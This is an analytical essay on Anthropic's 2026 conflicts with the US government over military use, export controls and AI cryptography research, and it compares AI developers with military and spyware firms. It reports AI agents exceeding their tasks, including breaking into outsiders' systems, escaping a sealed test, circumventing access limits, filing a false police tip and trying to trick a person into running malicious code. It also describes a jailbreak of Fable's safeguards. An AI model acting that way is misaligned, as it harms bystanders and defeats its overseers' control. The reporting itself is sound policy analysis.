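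Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and no settlement had been reported by early December.

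### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government's best argument is about democratic control. Congress and the courts limit what the military may do, and voters can replace the politicians in charge, whereas Amodei is unelected. A contractual ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" also needs interpreting, and a commander under attack cannot wait while lawyers decide whether it covers a drone-defence system. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer would see it as a veto. If every supplier added its own conditions, the military would have to plan around all of them.

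Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he argues that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Drawing on Anthropic's knowledge of its product, Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency may lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person. "All lawful uses" would permit that until Congress changed the law. Anthropic said it had never objected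 to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

That offer addresses much of the government's argument. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere if it does not want to depend on Anthropic's conditions. It can also reasonably forbid contractors to build Claude into its weapons. The fear of a supplier's veto justifies both steps, but not cutting Anthropic off from civilian agencies or from contractors' unrelated business.

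Buying elsewhere is a full answer for the Pentagon only while another company sells a comparable model. If one company were far ahead, its conditions would in effect become military policy, and the argument about elections would be much stronger.

### What the rivals accepted

In February 2026 the Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

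OpenAI's terms were closer to Anthropic's than the timing suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. But the agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes and tied these principles largely to existing law and policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a limit that only repeats the law does add little to it.

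Anthropic's refusal mostly moved the business to competitors, so the military could still get this kind of technology. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a court brief, but only in a personal capacity. A joint refusal by the leading developers would have left the Pentagon with fewer alternative suppliers.

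Anthropic kept some bargaining power because its models were good. In April it announced a new model, Mythos, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using it. The administration remained divided. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

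### A scandal about doing too little

The Pentagon complained that Anthropic would do too little for it, whereas the scandals involving private military companies and spyware vendors mostly came from companies that did too much for a client. Blackwater's guards fired into traffic while working for the State Department, and NSO supplied governments that spied on their critics.

The closest precedent is Paragon's break with Italy. But Paragon dropped a foreign customer after a scandal, while Anthropic refused its own government in advance. Anthropic's position is riskier because a home government can use procurement law, export controls and emergency powers against a company.

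Most rules for military contractors and spyware firms exist to stop a company from supplying something, and they offer little protection to a company that refuses to supply it. American liability law even favors companies that obey valid orders. Anthropic had to rely on the Constitution and the limits of procurement law, and the two courts disagreed about how far these protect a company that refuses.

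## Export controls on AI models in 2026: licensing by letter

Three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department used export law against the company. Its letter of 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later. By then OpenAI had also held back a model at the government's request, although no statute required either company to get permission to release a model.

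### What the models could do

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview, the version it had offered to selected organisations in April, could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software without human help. Spyware vendors pay specialists to do the same work, but defenders can also use such a model to fix flaws before attackers find them. The partners in Anthropic's defensive programme, Glasswing, include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

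On 9 June the company released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 adds safeguards for general use (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 went mostly to vetted organisations, according to DW. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests and block them. A user who bypassed them, which the industry calls a jailbreak, could use some of the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos customers.

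OpenAI later divided access in a similar way. In September it announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had a commercial reason to stress how powerful their models were. But in June the Five Eyes intelligence agencies also warned that companies had little time to prepare for AI-powered attacks: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*).

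### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on these models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section that creates it authorises mandatory licensing.

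The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

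The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised it with the White House. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

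Access returned in stages:

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Mostly vetted organisations | General public |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Listed organisations, including their foreign employees | Nobody |
| 1 July | A set of US organisations, with other partners to follow | General public |

*US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*, published by ICT Business, reports that before the department lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable less useful to people who defend computer systems. Anthropic also promised to cooperate more closely with the government,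 and it is drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon and other partners. GovConWire reports that the scale will rate how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to weaponize and to discover.

Cybersecurity Dive reports Anthropic's claim that CAISI's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If this is true, the shutdown closed a narrow gap in a product that the government's own experts already thought was well protected.

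### What crosses the border

The order raised an unusual legal question, because using an AI model does not obviously export anything. When someone in Paris sends Fable a question, a server runs the model and returns text. The model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, stay on the server. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that American developers typically keep those servers in the United States, so users abroad get access to a capability rather than a copy of the model.

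Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June shows that the department treated Mythos 5 itself, and not only its answers, as subject to export licensing. The letter waived the need for a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" the model, "including deemed exports". Treating only the answers as exports would not explain the ban, which covered every use of the models, however harmless. Some answers might contain technical information that already needs a licence, but most would not.

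If an American laboratory shows controlled blueprints to a foreign engineer inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country, because the engineer can take the knowledge there. Someone who uses Fable learns what is in its answers but not its weights, and could not rebuild the model at home.

The government has not published the June letter, so lawyers have had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely one. That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers,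 but before June no known letter had covered all foreigners.

The best argument for the order is that the method of delivery should not matter, because an attacker who rents a tool can do as much damage as one who owns a copy. Export law already covers software and know-how, and the department has signalled for years that it considers advanced AI within its powers. Spyware is a parallel case, since Israel licensed Pegasus customer by customer even though NSO ran part of the system itself. American law also treats some services as exports, including MPRI's courses in Croatia, but under the State Department's separate rules for arms.

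Several points count against the order. In 2009 the Commerce Department itself advised that a company renting out computing power over the internet was not exporting, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about transfers to cover "mere usage". The order may be weakest if the department relied on its power over weapons of mass destruction. That term normally means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the department would have to connect its power over them to a complaint about software flaws.

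The disclaimer in the executive order of 2 June applies only to the voluntary framework and does not limit what the Commerce Department may do under export law. The contradiction between the order and export licensing is therefore political rather than legal.

There is a reasonable case for controlling remote access to dangerous models, but existing law gives such controls weak support. A judge might still have deferred to the government, since the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the department lifted the order before any court ruled on it. Congress could settle the matter by defining remote access to such models as an export.

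### Security or leverage

The complaint came from Amazon, which supports the government's security explanation. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little reason to invent a problem. Fable was open to the general public, and officials who believed someone could turn it into a hacking tool had reason to act before they finished checking. They also restored access soon after Anthropic addressed the reported technique.

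The scope of the order is harder to explain. Anthropic said the jailbreak affected Fable, but the government also cut off the vetted organisations that used Mythos, some of which were looking for flaws in critical systems. The order barred close allies as completely as China. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling" because the administration had been loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China.

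Anthropic was also the only developer to receive such a letter, even though it said that rival models could find the same flaws. This led to speculation that the administration was singling the company out, since the letter came after the supply-chain designation. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 weaken that theory somewhat. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of partners it had named to officials. OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon but still had to wait to release the model more widely. However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after launching.

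A real security worry probably prompted the letter, but nobody outside the government can tell how far hostility to Anthropic shaped its terms. The government could have made this easier to judge by publishing its reasons. Some critics also blame Anthropic, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who attributed the episode to Amodei's "fear mongering". Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

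Foreign governments drew a different lesson, that relying on another country's AI is risky. On 5 June a presidential memorandum had instructed American security agencies to ensure no company could switch off an AI system they depended on. A week later the government made Anthropic switch off a system that American allies depended on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

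### A framework nobody has published

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the June order had called for, but it declined to publish the text. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now acts as a licensing authority because it sets the standards a model must meet and decides who gets early access and when the public may use it.

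Officials' own words support this. When the controls on Anthropic ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he did not name.

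The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, and some of its warnings are hypothetical. For example, it imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a model and refusing it to the Democrats. Its central point, which does not depend on such cases, is that a developer may legally ignore the government's request to delay a release, but every developer has known since June that the government can take a model off the market in one evening by sending a letter. OpenAI might have agreed to wait anyway, so its cooperation does not prove that it felt threatened.

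A formal licence would protect developers better in some ways. Israel's export law lists the grounds on which officials can refuse a spyware sale, but an American AI developer that disagrees with the NSA's assessment has no published standard to cite and no clear route of appeal. The think tank would keep the power to restrict models, but wants Congress to grant it temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic has asked for something similar.

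### China's draft leaves remote access alone

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The controls are part of a wider revision of its technology-export catalogue, which would ban 14 more technologies and restrict another 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government functions.

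Unlike the American order, the draft would not control remote use. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft does not need to settle what a remote user receives, because the control applies only when the technology itself moves. The exemption for remote use also suits companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have been winning customers abroad. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would stay outside the controls, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

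China's commerce ministry said one purpose of the draft was to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. The exemption for remote access fits that purpose badly, since a foreign attacker could use such a system through a website. A desire to keep valuable technology from rivals explains the draft better.

China published its draft and took comments until 15 November, whereas the American order was a private letter with immediate effect. But companies in China had to register some transfers from the day the draft appeared, and Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Both governments evidently use private talks with developers alongside their formal rules. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) also notes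 that the two governments have made progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

### The cryptography disclosures

By late 2026 the US government wanted a say in research as well as releases. Internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody is supposed to be able to solve quickly. A weakness in the mathematics is worse than an ordinary software flaw, because no single update can fix it and everyone who uses the algorithm has to switch to another.

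In July Anthropic published two findings of this kind from Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other improved attacks on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. The newer post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

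The announcement followed a confusing week, which *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reconstructs. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to the new standards faster. Its notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". On the same day the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes that Reuters could not at first reconcile the two statements. Both can be true, because a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still expose messages sent today if adversaries store them to read later. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already doing this.

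Officials had also asked the companies to stop. A Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's stopped in November. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied. The joint statement did not mention a pause, and it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

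Goldwasser's argument is strong if rivals are close behind, because defenders then lose time that attackers use. The NSA reportedly fears that China could steal the American companies' work, in which case continuing the research might help China more than stopping it would. Which risk is greater depends on how well the companies guard their findings and how far other countries have progressed, and little is public about either.

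According to Reuters, the NSA is considering longer-lasting rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses, and the agency would see any significant finding first. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said the government is right to make such decisions. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American ones, so seeing findings first would let it exploit a weakness before anyone else heard of it.

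Reuters could not determine whether these rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the export of encryption programs and largely failed. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that those controls violated a mathematician's freedom of speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A researcher whom the NSA forbade to publish could make the same argument today, but the companies that have agreed to pause are unlikely to make it on the researcher's behalf.

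## Where the comparison with AI developers holds and where it fails

The argument from precedent uses the history of military companies and spyware vendors to predict how AI developers and their home states will behave. It runs as follows:

1. AI developers build capabilities that states want for coercion.
2. They depend on a home state for permission to sell and for custom.
3. In the older industries, arrangements of this kind had known results, such as licences that followed foreign policy and penalties that spared the client.
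4. Similar results should therefore be expected from AI developers.

The conclusion does not strictly follow, because AI developers could resemble the older firms in the first two respects but lack whatever caused the results.

### How far the premises hold

States want these capabilities. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, received dedicated AI funding for the first time in 2026 and intends to use the technology for both attack and defence. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive work and that about half a dozen of the company's engineers work inside the agency. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, and Small Wars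 Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed the model's use in live attacks.

The premise about dependence is only half true. The June export letter showed that a developer needs its home state's permission. But the Pentagon agreement was small for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Tools*. NSO and Executive Outcomes, by contrast, had few customers other than governments. The US government has power over Anthropic mainly because it can disrupt the company's sales to everyone else.

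Agencies can also come to depend on the developer. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

The evidence from the older industries is weaker than the phrase "known results" suggests, since most of the cases came to light through scandals and every pattern has exceptions. It helps to ask what caused each pattern and whether AI shares that cause. Licences follow foreign policy because the governments that grant them also conduct diplomacy, and this applies to AI models as much as to Pegasus. Conditions on use fail when only the client can see how it uses the product. Whether an AI developer can also see that use depends on where the model runs.

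### Skill, customers and money

Most of the older firms, from Executive Outcomes to Trenchant, sold skills that people had learned in state service. Frontier AI developers built their models with private money and largely civilian research. A government therefore has less control over these developers' staff than over former spies. The United States, for example, restricts the work that its former spies can do for foreign governments.

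The best reply is that the developers' staff are now moving into state service. In an older example, IBM reportedly posted 250 employees to Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to install and maintain the US military's data-processing equipment. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made a similar point about Anthropic's engineers to CPO Magazine: "The tool changed. The operating model did not." He is right about how such engineers work with an agency, but the knowledge of how to train the model remains in a civilian company, and most of its staff have never promised a government to keep it secret.

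AI models are also general-purpose products, and more than a billion people use them. Few people outside NSO and its clients noticed when the Commerce Department blacklisted the company, but when the department restricted Fable 5, programmers and businesses around the world lost a tool they used for ordinary work. A state that punishes an AI developer therefore harms many bystanders, which makes a long shutdown harder to sustain.

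However, developers already sell their most dangerous capabilities separately. Anthropic restricts Mythos mostly to vetted organisations, and OpenAI has offered governments a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. A state could license these versions customer by customer, as Israel does with Pegasus, without restricting the general product. This works only as long as the general product's safeguards hold, because Anthropic's general model, Fable 5, has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5.

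An AI developer acquires the ability to attack partly as a by-product of other work. NSO's engineers set out to break into phones, whereas a model that is good at repairing software is also good at finding flaws to exploit. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) reports that, as Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak behind the June order consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, a request programmers make every day. An AI developer also has enough other business to survive refusing coercive work, which a spyware vendor does not.

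However, an attack capability is no longer just a by-product once a company removes the safeguards, offers the resulting model to selected customers and sends engineers to help them use it. This argument is persuasive for the NSA's use of Mythos but much weaker for a programmer's use of Fable on a laptop.

Wealth gives an AI developer influence over future rules but little protection from an order that takes effect immediately. Anthropic, worth hundreds of times as much as NSO, could afford long lawsuits and fought its supply-chain designation in two courts at once. Yet it obeyed the export letter the same evening. Its main offices and much of its computing power are in the United States, so it could not easily move to another country as Intellexa did.

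Bargaining power depends more on whether the client can change suppliers. Cyber Command is trying to make sure it can. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that it is building systems that let operators switch between models from any vendor, even "an open-source made-in-China model".

### Who can watch the product and withdraw it

Most customers use an AI model hosted on remote servers, so the developer can check requests automatically, block some of them and close an account. A military company cannot take back its training once soldiers have learned it. The AI developer's controls look like a remedy for the weakness of older licences, where the client made a promise and nobody checked that it was kept.

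But the remedy is weakest for the customers that matter most here, militaries and intelligence agencies. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do on classified systems, and an intelligence agency is very unlikely to let a supplier read its list of targets. Even a developer that could see how its customers used its model might prefer not to look, for the same commercial reasons that NSO had in Poland.

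A developer can more realistically withdraw support. Even a client that runs a model on its own computers needs new versions, much as a Pegasus client needs new exploits. If the developer stops supplying new versions, the old model will still work, but it will soon fall behind rivals' models and defenders' software.

### Rivals and open models

That power lasts only while the client has no good substitute. In August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models. Riegler and colleagues cite an experiment called AgentFlow, in which a model that anyone can download found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. The experiment ran for a week on 192 specialised chips, which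 most amateurs could not afford but a small state easily could.

Spyware buyers could also switch suppliers, but they still had a vendor that another government could sanction or a victim could sue. Someone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it without a supplier. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) distinguishes AI capabilities that someone controls access to from those that have already spread. The history of licensed firms is mainly useful for understanding the controlled capabilities.

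A model that is a few months ahead of the free ones may still be worth paying for. A software flaw is valuable to an attacker only until somebody fixes it, and defenders also use the best models to look for flaws. An agency that relied on an older, free model would often find that defenders had already discovered the same flaws.

### A product that acts unasked

Pegasus attacked only the phones its operators chose. But an AI agent, a model that can run programs or fill in forms, works out its own steps towards a goal and may take some that nobody wanted.

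In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of such behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

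Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and the police learned of it from Anthropic almost 12 weeks later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic calls most of the behaviour it reported "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

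Other incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems during hacking tests. Claude was told the tests were simulations with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The problem is not confined to one developer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that the misbehaviour in British tests included an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code.

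How common this is depends on the setting. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of Claude's activity and found no other cases as severe as the four. But in a single British hacking test, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off the usual cyber safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. The British figure is probably the better guide to the risk for a government hacking unit, because Mythos 5 also runs without those safeguards for approved partners, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Still, we can't use 43 runs of one exercise to estimate the failure rate in operations supervised by trained staff.

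Hired people sometimes exceed their orders, as Blackwater's guards did at Nisour Square, so clients face a similar problem of control with contractors and AI models. Responsibility is harder to assign when a model exceeds its instructions, because a court can't convict and imprison a model the way it could the guards. The developer, the operator and the client can also each say that they never asked for the act.

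The laws of war have a related gap. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. To count as direct participation under the ICRC's guidance, an act must cause harm in one causal step or be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) argues that a civilian who gives an autonomous hacking system a broad goal and walks away meets neither condition. The guidance would then treat this person like a weapons designer, who participates only indirectly.

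One could answer that the guidance already counts laying a mine as direct participation, even though the mine explodes later and without its owner. Saito and colleagues reply that whoever lays a mine has made the important decisions in advance. This is convincing for a vague goal such as disrupting an enemy's economy, but less so for an order to disable one named server.

### Design choices and constant updating

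Mouratidi's *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* (2026) uses a legal comparison with military companies and conventional weapons makers to examine what is new about military AI suppliers. No treaty directly binds AI suppliers or military companies, but voluntary codes and the duties of their client states restrain both. The security industry's International Code of Conduct could arguably cover military AI as a form of operational support, but its drafters had armed guards in mind.

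Like weapon makers, most AI engineers design a system before any war and far from it, so they seldom take a direct part in hostilities. Mouratidi thinks only engineers who work alongside the forces might plausibly do so. AI companies and weapon makers also both risk their premises becoming military targets. Mouratidi cites Amazon's data centres, which Iran attacked, apparently because of the company's role in US and Israeli targeting.

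She finds two important differences. The first is how much a company's design choices matter. Engineers decide in advance which data to train on and how to present a recommendation, and those decisions affect what a commander later sees as a target. The second is the need for continuous updating. A deployed model is usually "frozen", but conditions in a war change, so people have to monitor its performance and retrain it. An army therefore buys something closer to a service than a weapon, and the supplier's staff stay involved. Some governments would like to take over maintenance after the sale but admit that they lack the expertise.

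Design choices made in advance are less novel than this suggests, as the country blocks in Pegasus show. Updating is the stronger point, and in the United States it could weaken the government-contractor defence, which depends on precise specifications. Mouratidi reports that armies are moving away from fixed requirements and buying basic versions that suppliers develop further. If the government never specified how the model should identify a target, the company might be unable to use the defence.

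Mouratidi also worries that companies' practices could become the accepted standard for what the law requires, because courts rule on violations slowly and rarely. Similarly, the private security industry wrote its own code of conduct before the UN could agree on an instrument.

### The closest match

The comparison holds best where a company builds AI tools for breaking into computers and sells them to governments. Twenty, a company in Arlington, Virginia, does this openly. Its chief executive, Joseph Lin, told Axios that it was founded "to industrialize cyber warfare" (*Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion*, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025), former military hackers and cybersecurity professionals started the company to automate and speed up break-ins. The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber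 weapons just became a $1bn unicorn* reports that it employs veterans of Cyber Command and the NSA and has investment from In-Q-Tel, a CIA-linked fund. Forbes found its first contracts in federal records (*The Pentagon Is Spending Millions On AI Hackers*).

The comparison fits the large developers' government work less closely. For example, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise in November.

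| Supplier | Client | What is known | What is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty | US Cyber Command | Contract from summer 2025 worth up to $12.6 million | Targets and results |
| Twenty | US Navy | Research contract worth $240,000 | What the research covers |
| Anthropic | NSA | About six engineers reportedly on site to help use Mythos | Whether Mythos takes part in live attacks |
| Google | Pentagon | Reported deal to use Gemini in classified operations | Which operations |
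| OpenAI | NATO | Access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI | Whether NATO may use it to attack |

Almost none of the differences discussed so far apply to Twenty. Its skills come partly from state service, it sells attack tools on purpose, and it has raised only $138 million. Because its known clients are American, it resembles Trenchant more than NSO. The risks to watch are therefore theft by insiders and, if it starts selling to allies, ignoring export licence requirements as the DarkMatter managers did.

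Twenty has not said which AI models its software uses. SiliconANGLE (2026) infers from Twenty's funding that the company probably has not built a frontier model, which would need billions of dollars' worth of hardware. If so, the model's developer is further up the supply chain, like a researcher who sells an exploit to a spyware vendor.

An experiment by Riegler and colleagues suggests why the firm in the middle matters. They built a set of hand-made tools around a very small model, and the combination found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the tools, the model could not trigger any of the flaws and correctly identified the faulty line in only two cases. One small test with planted flaws is weak evidence of how dangerous small models are, but it does show that a rule aimed only at the model's developer can miss whoever turns the model into a weapon. Riegler and colleagues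 note that the EU's AI Act does not clearly cover that party.

The comparison with military companies would be stronger if such firms carried out attacks themselves. The Record cites a Bloomberg report that the US cyber strategy might enlist private companies in offensive operations. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, Lin asked for software that attacks "under human authorization at machine speed". Nextgov's *Experts press for large‑scale US offensive cyber operations at House hearing* (2026) reports that Drew Bagley of the security company CrowdStrike warned at the same hearing that letting victims hack back could harm bystanders and provoke retaliation. Under Lin's proposal, a person who approves actions at machine speed may also not have time to judge them.

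### A flaw in a widely used phone

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds a flaw in a popular phone and writes a working zero-click exploit for it. The developer now has an exploit that a spyware vendor would pay millions of dollars for.

Under the spyware rules, the company could send the exploit to the phone's maker in any country, because the Wassenaar control exempts the disclosure of flaws. It would need an export licence to supply the know-how to a foreign intelligence service for an attack. Selling the exploit to an American agency would not be an export. The 2023 executive order on commercial spyware would probably not stop that sale either, because it targets complete surveillance products with a record or risk of abuse. The rules would not require the company to tell the phone's maker about the flaw.

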